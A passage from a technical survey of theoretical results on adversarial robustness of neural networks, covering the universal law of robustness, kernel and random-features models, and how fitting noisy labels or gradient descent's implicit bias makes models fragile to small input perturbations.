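A year later, Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a version that covers almost any model with p adjustable parameters, including deep networks. The first of its three assumptions is that a small change in the parameters changes the function only slightly, and that no parameter is larger than some power of n and d. The second is that the labels are noisy, so that their variance given the input, averaged over inputs, is a positive number σ².

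The third assumption, isoperimetry, is that for every function with Lipschitz constant L, the output at a random input differs from its average by more than t with probability at most 2 exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), where c is a constant. When the input dimension d is large, a smooth function is therefore almost constant across the data, with typical deviations from its average of order L/√d. Uniform points on a sphere and suitably scaled Gaussian vectors both satisfy isoperimetry. The theorem also allows a mixture of k clusters that each have this property, if k is small enough compared with n.

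Under these assumptions, the following holds with high probability for all functions in the model class at once. If a function's mean squared error on the training data is at most σ² − ε, then its Lipschitz constant is at least of order

(ε/σ) · √(nd/p)

up to logarithmic factors. For a two-layer network p is about md, which gives the conjectured √(n/m).

The idea of the proof is easiest to see with coin-flip labels. To fit them, a function with Lipschitz constant L, chosen before the data are drawn, must output +1 at about half the inputs and −1 at the other half. But its outputs concentrate around their average, which cannot be close to both +1 and −1, so the function takes at least one of these values with probability only about exp(−d/L²) per input. The chance that it fits all n examples is therefore about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters contains infinitely many functions, but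 each is close to one of about exp(p) functions on a grid, ignoring logarithms in the exponent. The chance that any of them fits is at most about exp(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless L is at least of order √(nd/p).

When the labels are only partly noise, Bubeck and Sellke apply the same argument to the noise alone. A model's training error can fall below σ² only if its outputs correlate with that noise, and the outputs of a smooth function from a small class are very unlikely to do so.

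### What the bound gives for MNIST

MNIST has n = 60,000 training images of d = 784 pixels, so √(nd/p) is about 6.9 for a network with p = 1 million parameters. If inputs have norm 1 and outputs are ±1, a Lipschitz constant of 6.9 guarantees resistance only to perturbations below about 15% of the input's norm. Reducing the bound to 1 would take 47 million parameters. With 60,000 parameters, just enough to fit the labels, the bound is 28 and the guarantee covers only perturbations below about 3.6% of the norm, or 1/√d.

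These figures set every constant and logarithm in the theorem to 1. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026), which adapts the law to other kinds of data and to models with several outputs, gives the constants explicitly. Its lower bound includes a factor of ε/512, where ε is at most 1, which reduces the 6.9 to less than 0.014. A bound this small rules nothing out, because any function that takes both values +1 and −1 on the unit sphere has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1. The law therefore shows how the necessary number of parameters grows with n and d, but it does not give a usable threshold for a particular network.

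Bubeck and Sellke nevertheless compared their law with results from adversarially trained MNIST networks from 2018. The robust accuracy of those networks jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. Both parameter counts are well below the 47 million that the law gives if every pixel counts as a dimension, but images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels. With an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law predicts 1 to 10 million parameters. For ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, similar reasoning gave 10 to 100 billion, while the largest robustly trained networks at the time had at most about a billion. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative, and the choice of effective dimension alone changes the prediction tenfold.

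The growth rate is the best possible. A function with a smooth bump of height yᵢ around each training input fits the data with a bounded Lipschitz constant and takes n(d + 1) parameters to specify. Bubeck and Sellke also match the bound for smaller p, up to logarithmic factors, by first projecting the inputs onto fewer dimensions.

### Unbounded weights

The limit on parameter size is necessary in general. Bubeck and Sellke constructed a three-layer network with a single adjustable parameter, which selects a function from a list long enough to contain a fairly smooth one that fits most of the labels, whatever they are. The original conjecture concerned two-layer networks with weights of any size, so their theorem did not settle it.

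Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, claims a proof for ReLU and other piecewise-linear activations, with a bound weaker by one logarithmic factor. A two-layer ReLU network consists of linear pieces that meet along hyperplanes, where neurons switch on or off and the gradient jumps. A typical point on one hyperplane lies on no other, so jumps at other hyperplanes cannot cancel the jump there. If the network has Lipschitz constant L, each jump is at most 2L. A network with small L therefore has only small jumps, even if its individual weights are huge and mostly cancel, and the proof applies the counting argument to the jumps instead of the weights.

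The preprint also proves a version in which the number of distinct hyperplanes replaces the number of neurons. Neurons that switch along the same hyperplane count only once, so making a network wider with duplicate neurons does not weaken the bound. The argument does not extend to smooth activations, for which the conjecture remains open.

### Necessary but not sufficient

The bound on the Lipschitz constant falls as p grows, but the constant itself need not fall. Wang and colleagues trained lazy networks, the widest of which had almost eight times nd parameters, so the law does not restrict them. Yet the perturbation needed to fool these widest networks shrank roughly as 1/√d.

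A model that violates the law's condition is not necessarily fragile either. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can interpolate the data while its average squared gradient is exponentially small. A model with far fewer than nd parameters must be steep somewhere, but perhaps only where inputs almost never fall.

The law also does not cover accuracy on new data. The network with one neuron per example fits its training set smoothly, but it outputs exactly zero outside the caps, and a new random point on the sphere almost certainly lies outside all of them. Coin-flip labels contain no pattern to learn, but the same construction would fail to learn one even if it existed. Smooth memorisation takes about nd parameters, but a robust classifier must also be accurate on new data.

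Finally, the law applies only to models that fit the noise. Without label noise, a small model can be both smooth and perfectly accurate. Even with noise, the bound does not apply if training stops once the error reaches σ², as Bubeck and Sellke suggest.

### Random features remain fragile

Bombari and colleagues asked in 2023 when having enough parameters is sufficient for ordinary training to produce a robust model. They studied two models whose outputs are linear in the trained parameters and zero before training. After gradient descent has fitted the labels, the prediction at a new input z is

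f(z) = Σ cᵢ K(z, xᵢ), summed over i = 1, …, n

Here K(z, xᵢ) is the inner product of the features of z and xᵢ, which measures their similarity. The coefficients cᵢ take the values that make f fit the training labels.

The gradient of f at z is the same weighted sum of the gradients of the similarities. Bombari and colleagues subtract the average features of the data and collect these gradients in an "interaction matrix" with d rows and n columns. Column i points in the direction that most quickly raises z's similarity to example i. The model's sensitivity depends on the size of this matrix and on how large the coefficients must be to fit the labels.

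Their first theorem concerns the random features model, where training adjusts only the m output weights, so p = m. The inputs have norm √d, average to zero and satisfy the same concentration property as in the universal law. The labels contain independent noise. The activation function is smooth and has a nonzero average slope over standard normal inputs, as tanh and smoothed versions of the ReLU do. Up to logarithmic factors, m must be much larger than both n and d, and n must be much smaller than d^1.5. The theorem also requires (log m)⁸ to be much smaller than d. Under these conditions, the sensitivity at a fresh input is, with high probability, at least of order n^(1/6).

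This lower bound does not depend on m. Doubling the width doubles every similarity and every entry of the interaction matrix but halves the coefficients needed to fit the labels, so the sensitivity stays the same. When m is far above nd, the universal law gives no information, but this theorem shows that the model is still fragile.

If the activation's average slope, b, is not zero, the activation has a linear part, which adds about b²m(z · xᵢ)/d to the similarity between z and xᵢ. The gradient of this term is b²m xᵢ/d, and its length is b²m/√d. Over n columns, the total size of the matrix (the square root of its summed squared entries) is b²m√(n/d), and Bombari and colleagues prove that this is the leading term. For an even activation such as x², where opposite inputs give the same output, b is zero. The leading part of the similarity then depends on (z · xᵢ)², and its gradient is smaller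 by a factor of about √d because the inputs are nearly perpendicular.

The exponent 1/6 comes from the limit on the sample size. For n of at least d, the steps of the proof together give a lower bound on sensitivity of order d/√n times the standard deviation of the noise. The factor d/√n is √d when n = d and falls to d^(1/4), or n^(1/6), as n approaches d^1.5. For images of 784 pixels, d^1.5 is about 22,000, so the full MNIST training set is outside the theorem's range. Bombari and colleagues leave open whether the limit on n is necessary. Because the bound is proportional to the noise, the theorem gives no lower bound when the labels are clean.

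### A kernel model that meets the bound

The second theorem concerns the NTK model of a two-layer network with a zero-output start and p = md. The activation must be even. The number of examples must be smaller than p by a logarithmic factor, and m can be at most proportional to d. If n is also at most proportional to m, the sensitivity at a fresh input is at most of order

log m · √(nd/p)

with high probability. This matches the universal lower bound up to the logarithm. The sensitivity therefore stays bounded once p exceeds nd by a logarithmic factor, and Bombari and colleagues count such a model as robust. When m is well below n, their bound rises to about (n/m) · log m and no longer matches the law.

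Because gradient descent on a suitably scaled network gives nearly the same function, Bombari and colleagues regard the theorem as a proof of the second conjecture, which says that the whole range of trade-offs is achievable. The theorem proves the conjecture only in part. Their result covers the gradient at typical inputs, while the conjecture concerns the Lipschitz constant. The result also matches the conjectured rate only for widths between about n and d, whereas the conjecture allows n to be any fixed power of d.

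They compared tanh with x² in both models, using 400, 800 and 1,600 examples. The inputs were either random vectors with d = 1,000 or images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. On the random vectors, the sensitivity with x² kept falling as the number of parameters grew. With tanh it levelled off, and for the NTK model the plateau was about ten times higher than the values for x². The two activations also gave clearly different results on the real images.

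The tanh networks had the same zero-output start, so removing the random starting function was not enough to make them robust. The theorem requires an even activation partly because this simplifies the proof, but Bombari and colleagues conjecture that the symmetry may be essential. However, an NTK model with an even activation gives the same output for x and −x, so it cannot fit two opposite points with different labels.

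### Why the two theorems on lazy networks agree

This result is compatible with Wang and colleagues' theorem that lazy networks are fragile, because the two apply to different networks. The fragility in Wang and colleagues' theorem comes from the random starting function, which Bombari and colleagues remove by starting the network at zero output. Bombari and colleagues also use an even activation, which excludes the ReLU that Wang and colleagues use. In high dimension, the widths do not overlap either, since one theorem needs at least d^2.4 neurons and the other allows at most a multiple of d. Neither theorem determines whether a wide ReLU network with a zero-output start becomes robust.

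The limits on width also restrict the positive result to training sets with fewer examples than input dimensions. Bounded sensitivity requires the width m to be larger than the number of examples n by a logarithmic factor, but m cannot exceed a multiple of the input dimension d. A training set of 60,000 images with 784 pixels each is far outside this range.

A rough estimate, which is not in the paper, suggests the more serious problem that the output at a fresh input is also close to zero when m is far above n, which is where the sensitivity is low. Under the theorem's assumptions, a fresh input is nearly perpendicular to every training input, so its similarities to them are much smaller than an example's similarity to itself. Combined with the bounds used in the proof, this limits the output to about n/m, up to logarithmic factors. Bombari and colleagues assume an output of order 1 when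 they measure robustness. If the output is tiny, a small perturbation may still flip its sign, even though the gradient is small too.

By this estimate, the theorem proves that training finds a smooth interpolator, much like the network with one neuron per example, but it doesn't prove that training finds a robust and accurate classifier. The estimate may not apply to the MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments, because real images are more clustered than the theorem allows.

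### Average distance to the boundary

A classifier's robustness depends on how far inputs lie from its decision boundary, which the Lipschitz constant measures poorly. Multiplying the output by ten makes the constant ten times larger without changing any predictions. *The Price of Robustness* therefore proves a version of the law for "class stability", the average distance from an input to the nearest point with a different prediction.

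The main result covers finite sets of classifiers and defines p as the natural logarithm of the number of classifiers in the set. A network stored with 32-bit weights belongs to such a set, with p at most about 22 times its number of weights. Suppose the inputs satisfy isoperimetry and the best classifier in the set has an error rate R of at least ε on new data. Then, with high probability and under mild conditions, every classifier with a training error of at most R − ε has a class stability below the larger of two terms, one of order (1/ε)√(p/(nd)) and the other shrinking like 1/√d.

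For inputs of norm 1 and p close to n, a classifier that fits its training data this well has an average distance to the boundary of order 1/√d. For that average to stay a constant fraction of the norm, p must be at least of order nd. A small average distance is stronger evidence of fragility than a large Lipschitz constant, because it describes typical inputs rather than only the point where the classifier is steepest.

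For classifiers with continuous parameters, the result is weaker. It limits the ratio of the output's average size to the Lipschitz constant, which can be small just because the function is steep in one remote place. In both versions, enough parameters are again necessary but not sufficient.

*The Price of Robustness* trained networks with four or eight hidden layers to at least 99% accuracy on the training images, then estimated each image's distance to the decision boundary by attacking it with gradually larger perturbations. On CIFAR-10, the average distance grew with width and then levelled off, as did test accuracy, at around 50%. On MNIST, networks with step-function activations showed a similar dependence on width.

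These results fit the law but do not test it closely. The widest eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 had about 36 million parameters, while nd is about 154 million for 50,000 images, so the distance levelled off well before p reached nd. A smaller effective dimension could explain this. *The Price of Robustness* offers another possible explanation, that these networks had come close to the best stability a classifier of this type can reach. Wider networks were also more accurate, which makes it hard to separate the effect of size on robustness from its effect on learning in general.

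### From the law to robust predictions

Bubeck and Sellke described the relationship between their law and robust error on new data as a "fantastic open problem". More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, study it through the robust generalisation gap. This is the difference between a model's expected squared error under attack on new data and its average squared error under attack on the training data. For a function with Lipschitz constant L and attacks of size ρ, they prove that the gap is at least

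σ² − (√E + Lρ)²

where E is the ordinary training error. The derivation takes two steps. An attack of size ρ changes the output by at most Lρ, which limits the error under attack on the training data. On new data, no model can have an expected squared error below the noise level σ².

A function that interpolates the labels has E = 0, so its gap is at least σ² − L²ρ². With σ² = 0.1, L = 5 and attacks of 5% of the norm, this lower bound is 0.0375. Smoother functions have a larger guaranteed gap because their error under attack is lower on the training data, not because they do worse on new data. Most of the effect comes from noise rather than the attack, since an interpolating model has a gap of at least σ² even when ρ is zero.

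More and colleagues then use the gap to derive a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant for arbitrary bounded inputs. They build on *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), which removed the isoperimetry assumption and obtained a lower bound of order n^(1/d). Replacing ordinary error with error under attack leaves this order unchanged. The bound depends on the size of the attack only when they restrict the analysis to functions with small loss. The number of parameters does not appear in n^(1/d), and for MNIST the expression equals 1.014, which barely restricts the Lipschitz constant. More and colleagues formally connect interpolation to the robust generalisation gap, but they do not show that more parameters reduce robust error.

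Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, had already asked how large a network must be for robust classification. They assume that any two inputs with different labels are at least a fixed distance apart, so that a perfectly robust classifier exists. For a training set of n such points in d dimensions, a ReLU network with about nd parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors, can correctly classify every point and everything within a fixed radius of it. The best lower bound they prove for this task is of order √(nd), so fewer than nd parameters may be enough.

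Robustness on new data requires far more parameters in the worst case. Li and colleagues prove that the number needed for a low robust error can be exponential in d, even if a flat boundary separates the two classes and the perturbations are arbitrarily small. The theorem covers any type of model whose capacity to fit arbitrary labels (its VC dimension) grows at most polynomially with its number of parameters.

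Data with a flat boundary can still be hard to classify robustly. Suppose a flat sheet is divided into small cells, with one data point per cell, placed just above the sheet for one class and just below it for the other. The sheet classifies every point correctly, but a tiny perturbation can move a point across it. A robust boundary has to bend away from each point, so it must follow a pattern with exponentially many cells. If every point lies at least γ₀ from the flat boundary, a linear classifier with d parameters is robust to any perturbation smaller than γ₀.

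Li and colleagues suspect that networks that are robust on their training images often fail on new ones because of limited expressive power rather than weak training methods. Their theorem shows that this could be true, but not that natural images are a hard case. If the data lie on a smooth surface of much lower dimension, the required network size is exponential only in that dimension. Bubeck and Sellke cite estimates that put this dimension slightly above 10 for MNIST and at about 40 for ImageNet. If the required size were e raised to the dimension, MNIST would need about 22,000 parameters and ImageNet more than 10¹⁷. Neither figure is a prediction, because the theorem does not specify the constant in the exponent, but the difference shows how strongly the required size depends on the structure of the data.

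## The case that fitting noisy data is what destroys robustness

The law of robustness applies only to models that fit the noise in their training labels, so the noise may be what makes them fragile. An interpolating network outputs a wrong value at every training input whose label is wrong. If an attacker can move a new input onto one of those training inputs, the network makes the same error there. Hou and colleagues proved that a wide, lazily trained network is about as robust as any method can be if training stops at the right time. If training continues until the network has fitted the noise, its risk under attack grows without limit as the data accumulate. This second result requires so many examples that every small region of the input space contains several, which is realistic when each input is a handful of measurements but impossible for images.

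### The lowest risk any method can reach

In Hou and colleagues' regression problem, each label is yᵢ = f*(xᵢ) + ξᵢ, where f* is the true function and ξᵢ is independent noise with standard deviation σ. The true function has smoothness s, which for a whole number s means its derivatives up to order s have a bounded mean square. The inputs lie in the cube [0, 1]^d, and no part of the cube is empty or overcrowded. The attacker can move a new input x by up to r. The adversarial risk is the expected squared error, relative to f*(x), after the worst such move.

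Hou and colleagues prove that the best risk any method can guarantee for all such functions is of order

r^(2 min(1, s)) + n^(−2s/(2s+d))

Even a method that recovered f* exactly would incur the first term, because the value of f* itself changes when the attacker moves x. The second term is the usual error from learning a function from n noisy examples, and the attack does not increase it. For a good method, the attack therefore adds no more error than the slope of the true function makes unavoidable.

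If d = 5, s = 3 and r = 0.05 (about 4% of the norm of a typical point in the cube), then, ignoring constants, the first term is 0.0025 and the second falls to the same value at about 59,000 examples. More data reduces the risk substantially until that point, where the total is 0.005 and even unlimited data can only halve it.

### Early stopping as a filter

The network in the theorem has ReLU neurons, at least two hidden layers and a zero-output start, so it has no random starting function for an attacker to exploit. At infinite width, training follows an explicit formula. Let K be the n × n matrix of NTK values between the training inputs. Each eigenvector of K is a pattern of values across those inputs, and the training labels are a sum of such patterns. After training for a time t, the network has fitted a share

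1 − exp(−tλ/n)

of the pattern with eigenvalue λ.

The network first learns patterns that vary smoothly across the input space, because they have large eigenvalues. It is slower to learn patterns that jump between neighbouring inputs, which have small eigenvalues. Hou and colleagues show that the smallest eigenvalue is proportional, within constant factors, to the distance between the two closest training inputs. Inputs that are very close together have almost identical kernel values, so gradient descent takes a long time to give them different outputs.

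A smooth target consists mostly of patterns with large eigenvalues, while independent noise has about the same strength in every pattern. Stopping training at time t keeps the patterns with eigenvalues well above n/t and suppresses the rest, which removes most of the noise and little of the target. Ridge regression, which penalises the size of the learned function, has a similar effect with a penalty of about 1/t.

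If the smoothness s is greater than d/2, stopping at t = n^((d+1)/(2s+d)) achieves the best possible rate. At that time the learned function still has a bounded norm in the space of smooth functions, so moving an input by r typically changes the output by an amount of order r. Because the stopping time does not depend on r, the same one gives the best rate for clean inputs and for attacks of every size. It does depend on s, however, which is rarely known in practice.

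A network of width m matches the infinite-width formula to within about m^(−1/12), up to constants and logarithms. With a million neurons in each layer, that error is still about 0.3, so the guarantee effectively applies to the kernel model.

### What exact fitting costs

When training runs to convergence, the learned function passes through every noisy label. The ball of radius r around a new input x contains about n·r^d training inputs, up to a constant factor, and the attacker can move x to whichever of them has the largest noise. If the ball contains N training inputs and their noise is independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the largest noise is about σ√(2 ln N), so the squared error is of order σ² log N. Hou and colleagues prove that if n·r^d grows without limit, the adversarial risk is at least a constant times σ² log(n·r^d).

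The logarithm grows slowly: with a thousand training inputs in the ball, the largest noise value is a little over three standard deviations, and the squared error is about ten times the noise variance. But the risk eventually exceeds the risk of a model that outputs zero everywhere, which is bounded because f* is bounded.

The lower bound also holds before full convergence, for every training time above n^(1+6/d). With five dimensions and 59,000 examples, this threshold is about 3 × 10¹⁰, while the recommended stopping time is about 400. The theorem does not cover training times between the two.

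Nothing in the argument depends on neural networks, only on the function passing through the labels. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, had already analysed all methods that leave an error of at most δ at every training input. If δ is at most a fixed multiple of σ, the extra cost of such close fitting depends on how many training inputs a ball contains:

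- When n·r^d is close to zero, the cost is proportional to n·r^d, because the attacker gains only if the ball happens to contain a training input.
- When n·r^d is around 1, the cost is at least a constant, so more data no longer brings the risk to zero.
- When n·r^d exceeds a certain multiple of log n, the cost grows like log(n·r^d).

The extra risk disappears if δ is at least a certain multiple of √(log n), the scale of the largest noise value in the sample. If δ grows more slowly than that and r is at least about n^(−1/d), the risk falls more slowly than any power of n. The method must therefore avoid fitting most of the largest noise values, not just leave a small error at each training input.

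In the five-dimensional example with 59,000 training inputs, a ball of radius 0.05 contains 0.1 of them on average. The logarithmic bound is uninformative here because n·r^d reaches 1 only at 3.2 million examples. But interpolation already adds an error of about 0.1σ², which is 0.009 for σ = 0.3, compared with 0.005 for the best possible method, ignoring constants.

An interpolating method can become less robust as its training set grows, because more data puts more noisy points within the attacker's reach. Peng and Yang call this the "curse of sample size". They simulated it with one-dimensional inputs between −2 and 2 and perturbations of 0.1, about 9% of a typical input's size. When the sample grew from 80 to 300, the adversarial risk fell from 0.191 to 0.121 for an ordinary local polynomial fit but rose from 1.233 to 2.246 for an interpolating version of the same method.

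The argument also applies to classification, where noise means wrong labels. If 1% of labels are wrong and a ball contains 300 training inputs, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them has a wrong label. A classifier that fits every label then has a robust error of at least about 95%, however low its generalisation error.

### Risk curves during training

Hou and colleagues computed the exact infinite-width training path on three datasets: a sine curve in one dimension, a sine-based function in five dimensions, and medical records of diabetes patients with ten measurements each. They used perturbations of size 0, 0.02 and 0.05, the largest of which is 4% to 9% of a typical input's norm, depending on the dataset. Every curve of risk against training time was U-shaped. After its minimum, the risk rose steeply on the one-dimensional dataset and levelled off at a high value on the other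 two.

They regard all three datasets as confirming their lower bound, but only the one-dimensional data really test it. With 400 examples, the largest sample in a companion experiment, n·r^d is 20 in one dimension but about 0.0001 in five, so almost no ball in five dimensions contains a training input. Risk also rose late in training even with zero perturbation, so part of the increase is ordinary overfitting.

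Peng and Yang's experiment with a real network separates the two effects better. They trained a network with three hidden layers on data from 300 cars to predict fuel consumption from weight and horsepower. Between epochs 30 and 1,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the error on clean test inputs rose by 14%, from 0.595 to 0.681. Over the same epochs, the error rose from 1.313 to 3.042 when an attacker could change each feature by a tenth of its range (roughly 17% of the norm for evenly spread features). The error under attack was lowest at epoch 20, somewhat earlier than the clean error at epoch 30, even though the theory gives the same rate for both. With seven features instead of two, late training did less harm.

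Hou and colleagues trained a network with 100,000 neurons on ten noisy points in one dimension and plotted the learned function. The function was smooth when training stopped early but had sharp peaks at the noisy points when training ran to convergence.

Hou and colleagues also tested whether randomised smoothing could remove the peaks afterwards. This method runs the model on many randomly shifted copies of an input and combines the outputs. They used normally distributed shifts with a standard deviation of 0.1 and kept only outputs near the median. In one dimension, the risk stayed stable even after very long training, but the method worked poorly on the five-dimensional and medical data.

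A likely reason, which they do not discuss, is the number of training points the shifts cover. In one dimension with 400 examples, about 80 training points lie within 0.1 of an input, so their noise largely cancels. In five dimensions, a typical shift has length 0.22 and about one training point lies within that distance of an input, so combining the outputs mostly reproduces the noise of a single example.

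### Why low average error does not help

Interpolation is often harmless on clean data, a phenomenon called benign overfitting, but early stopping may still be needed for robustness. Peng and Yang give a simple example that takes the best non-interpolating estimate and changes its value only at the n training inputs, so that it matches their labels. The average error stays the same because a new input almost never coincides with a training input. An attacker, however, can move the input to one of those points, where the estimate reproduces the noise in the label.

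Interpolation by an ordinary wide ReLU network is not even benign when the dimension is fixed. Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the spikes*, proved that the clean error of a ReLU NTK model does not tend to zero if the model fits its training data noticeably better than the noise level allows. The same holds for any function that overfits this way without being much spikier than the minimum-norm interpolant, so benign overfitting in fixed dimension requires large derivatives.

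Haas and colleagues then built a kernel with such derivatives by adding a small, very narrow peak to a smooth kernel. Away from the training inputs the peaks vanish, so the prediction is close to that of ridge regression. At each training input, a peak adds the difference between the smooth prediction and the noisy label. In the version that Hou and colleagues analyse, each peak is about n^(−3/d) wide, while neighbouring inputs are typically n^(−1/d) apart. Together the peaks fill a share of the cube of order 1/n², so they hardly affect the average error.

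Three years after that construction, Hou and colleagues proved that its adversarial risk grows at least as fast as log(n·r^d), as does that of the ordinary NTK interpolant. The peaks are narrow enough to keep the average error low, but they don't limit the worst-case error, because an attacker needs only one peak within reach.

Peng and Yang's simulations include an interpolating method with proven optimal accuracy on clean data. With 80 examples and no attack, its risk was 0.093, close to the non-interpolating fit's 0.072. A perturbation of about 4% of a typical input's size raised the interpolating method's risk to 0.827 and the non-interpolating fit's to 0.158. For the smallest-norm two-layer ReLU network that fits the data, the risk rose from 0.823 to 2.639.

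Haas and colleagues also produced the peaks in a network by adding a small high-frequency sine wave to the ReLU. After training, they put the learned weights into a plain ReLU network, which removed the peaks and left the smooth part of the function. This suggests that a model could fit noisy data during training and have the peaks removed before use, though it would then no longer interpolate that data.

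### The same harm in a linear model

Fitted noise can also cause fragility without peaks. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, studied linear regression with more dimensions than examples, where the learned function has the same slope everywhere. Overfitting is benign here if a few high-variance directions carry most of the target and a very large number of low-variance directions absorb the noise.

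To fit the noise ξᵢ of one example, the minimum-norm solution adds roughly ξᵢxᵢ/‖xᵢ‖² to its coefficient vector, using only the low-variance part of xᵢ. There are so many low-variance directions that these n additions are nearly perpendicular to each other and to any new input. They barely change the prediction for a new input, which is why the clean error tends to zero. But their sum has length about σ√n divided by the norm of an input, and an attacker can move the input along that sum. The sensitivity, measured relative to the input's norm, is therefore at least of order σ√n, however many dimensions there are. With 10,000 examples and σ = 0.3, σ√n is 30, so a perturbation of about 3% of the norm changes the output by 1.

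Without noise, the minimum-norm solution is a projection of the true coefficient vector and so cannot be longer than it. Hao and Zhang therefore attribute the fragility to the fitted noise. They also found that, under further conditions on the data, any ridge penalty that keeps the adversarial risk bounded makes the clean error infinitely larger, in the limit, than that of the interpolant. The clean error can still tend to zero, but more slowly. Early stopping avoids this slowdown in Hou and colleagues' setting.

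### Interpolation without noise

Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) found in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* that interpolating clean labels can also harm robustness, so noise is not the whole explanation. They studied linear regression with independent normal inputs, with n and d growing in proportion, and allowed only perturbations that leave the true value unchanged.

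With fewer examples than dimensions, the minimum-norm solution captures only the part of the true coefficient vector that lies in the span of the training inputs. This part has a component perpendicular to the true vector, and the attacker moves the input in that direction. A ridge penalty shrinks the perpendicular component faster than it adds error along the true vector. The best penalty is zero on clean inputs, where both errors count equally, but some penalty helps under attack because the perpendicular error then counts more.

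Their formula also gives the size of the effect. Risk is scaled so that a model that always outputs zero has a risk of 1. With twice as many dimensions as examples, a perturbation of 0.4/√d of the norm and no noise, the risk under attack is 0.77 for the interpolant and 0.75 for the best ridge penalty. With noise of variance 0.2, the risks are 1.13 and 0.86, so most of the harm from interpolating in this example comes from the noise.

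Interpolating noiseless data does more harm as the ratio of dimensions to examples increases. With eight times as many dimensions as examples, the interpolant has a risk of 1.09, which is worse than always outputting zero. However, its clean error alone is 88% of the target's variance at that ratio. Donhauser and colleagues also found that early stopping improved the robust accuracy of networks that classify the digits 1 and 3, even after questionable images were removed from the data. Label noise therefore cannot explain all the loss of robustness.

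### Few examples in many dimensions

Bombari and colleagues' NTK models interpolate noisy labels and still have bounded sensitivity. This does not contradict the theorem on interpolants, because the theorem requires many training inputs in each perturbation ball. Their models have fewer training inputs than input dimensions, and the inputs are nearly perpendicular. Any two are therefore about 1.4 times their norm apart, and a perturbation of a few per cent of the norm never reaches another training input. The function can also return gradually from a noisy label to the true value, over a distance comparable to the norm, so it needs only a moderate slope.

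For n training inputs in a fixed dimension d, the gap between neighbouring inputs shrinks like n^(−1/d), so the slope needed to fit independent noise grows like n^(1/d). At the dimension of images, this growth factor barely exceeds 1, so having more inputs packed closer together adds almost nothing to the required slope. Peng and Yang note that higher dimension can reduce the harm for this reason.

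For images, the condition on n·r^d fails. If inputs were spread evenly over a cube with 784 dimensions, a training set would need more than 10⁷⁰⁰ examples to put one in a typical ball with a radius of 5% of the norm. Real images vary in far fewer directions, but even with ten dimensions the number is about ten billion. The lower bound of Hou and colleagues is therefore relevant to regression with a few variables but has almost no bearing on image classifiers. Hou and colleagues leave open the case where the dimension grows with the sample size.

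However, having few examples relative to the dimension is not enough for robustness. Hao and Zhang extended their linear result to a two-layer ReLU NTK model with more dimensions than examples and far more than nd parameters. Its clean error tends to zero while its adversarial risk, divided by the squared size of the perturbation, grows without limit. The random starting function does not cause this growth, because the network's scaling keeps that function's gradient bounded. Hou and colleagues object that the assumptions about the true function effectively reduce this model to a linear one.

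The activation function probably explains the difference from the robust NTK models. The ReLU has a linear part, through which the noise in every example adds to a slope shared by the whole input space. Bombari and colleagues' even activations have no linear part, and their results with tanh are also consistent with this explanation.

A linear classifier can also fit noisy labels and still be robust. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) proved in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* that adversarial training on two noisy clusters can achieve nearly the lowest possible risk under moderate attacks, even though the classifier fits the wrong labels. Hao and Zhang consider this consistent with their own theorem because the result requires low noise.

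## The case that gradient descent itself prefers fragile solutions

Random starting weights, too few parameters and noisy labels each explain some fragility, but a network can be fragile without any of them. Since 2022, several papers have studied data that fall into well-separated clusters with no wrong labels. Some networks classify such data accurately and withstand perturbations as large as a constant fraction of the input's norm. Gradient descent instead finds networks that are just as accurate but much easier to fool. These papers attribute the fragility to implicit bias, the tendency of a training algorithm to reach certain solutions among the many that fit the data.

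### Where long training leads

Most of this work rests on a theorem about late training that combines results of Lyu and Li (2019) and Ji and Telgarsky (2020). It covers the exponential loss exp(−y f(x)) and the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−y f(x))), which never reach zero. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, larger weights always reduce the loss, so the weights grow without limit and only their direction can converge. In a two-layer ReLU network, this direction determines every prediction, because rescaling all the weights and biases together doesn't change the output's sign.

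The theorem describes training by gradient flow, that is, with infinitely small steps. Suppose that the training loss becomes low enough to guarantee a correct prediction on every training example. (For the average exponential loss, this means below 1/n.) The direction of the weights then converges to that of a stationary point of the problem

minimise ‖θ‖²/2 subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for i = 1, …, n

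where θ lists all the weights and biases. A stationary point satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which are first-order conditions for a minimum, but it need not be a minimum, even a local one.

Under the KKT conditions, each neuron's weight vector is a weighted sum of training inputs. Only examples with yᵢ f(xᵢ) = 1 can appear in the sum. An example's coefficient is positive if its label matches the sign of the neuron's output weight and negative otherwise. The neuron's bias is the sum of these coefficients.

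For a linear classifier w · x, the same problem gives the boundary farthest from the training points. It need not give a robust network, because a network's ‖θ‖ measures the size of the weights, not the slope of the output. The norm also includes the biases, which can make a network more robust without making it steeper.

The theorem holds for any width and any starting weights. Because the weights grow without limit, they leave the lazy regime. The random starting function, which causes the fragility in Wang and colleagues' theorem, becomes negligible compared with what the network has learned.

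### Nearly orthogonal training points

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) applied this theorem to robustness. Its simplest example has d mutually perpendicular training points of norm √d, half in each class, and compares two networks with one neuron per training point.

In the first network, neuron j computes σ(2xⱼ · x/d − 1), which is 1 at its own training point and 0 at the others. Turning that neuron off or another one on takes a perturbation at least half as long as the input. In the second network, neuron j computes σ(xⱼ · x/d), with no bias. This network gives the same outputs on the training points with smaller weights, so it does better on the margin problem.

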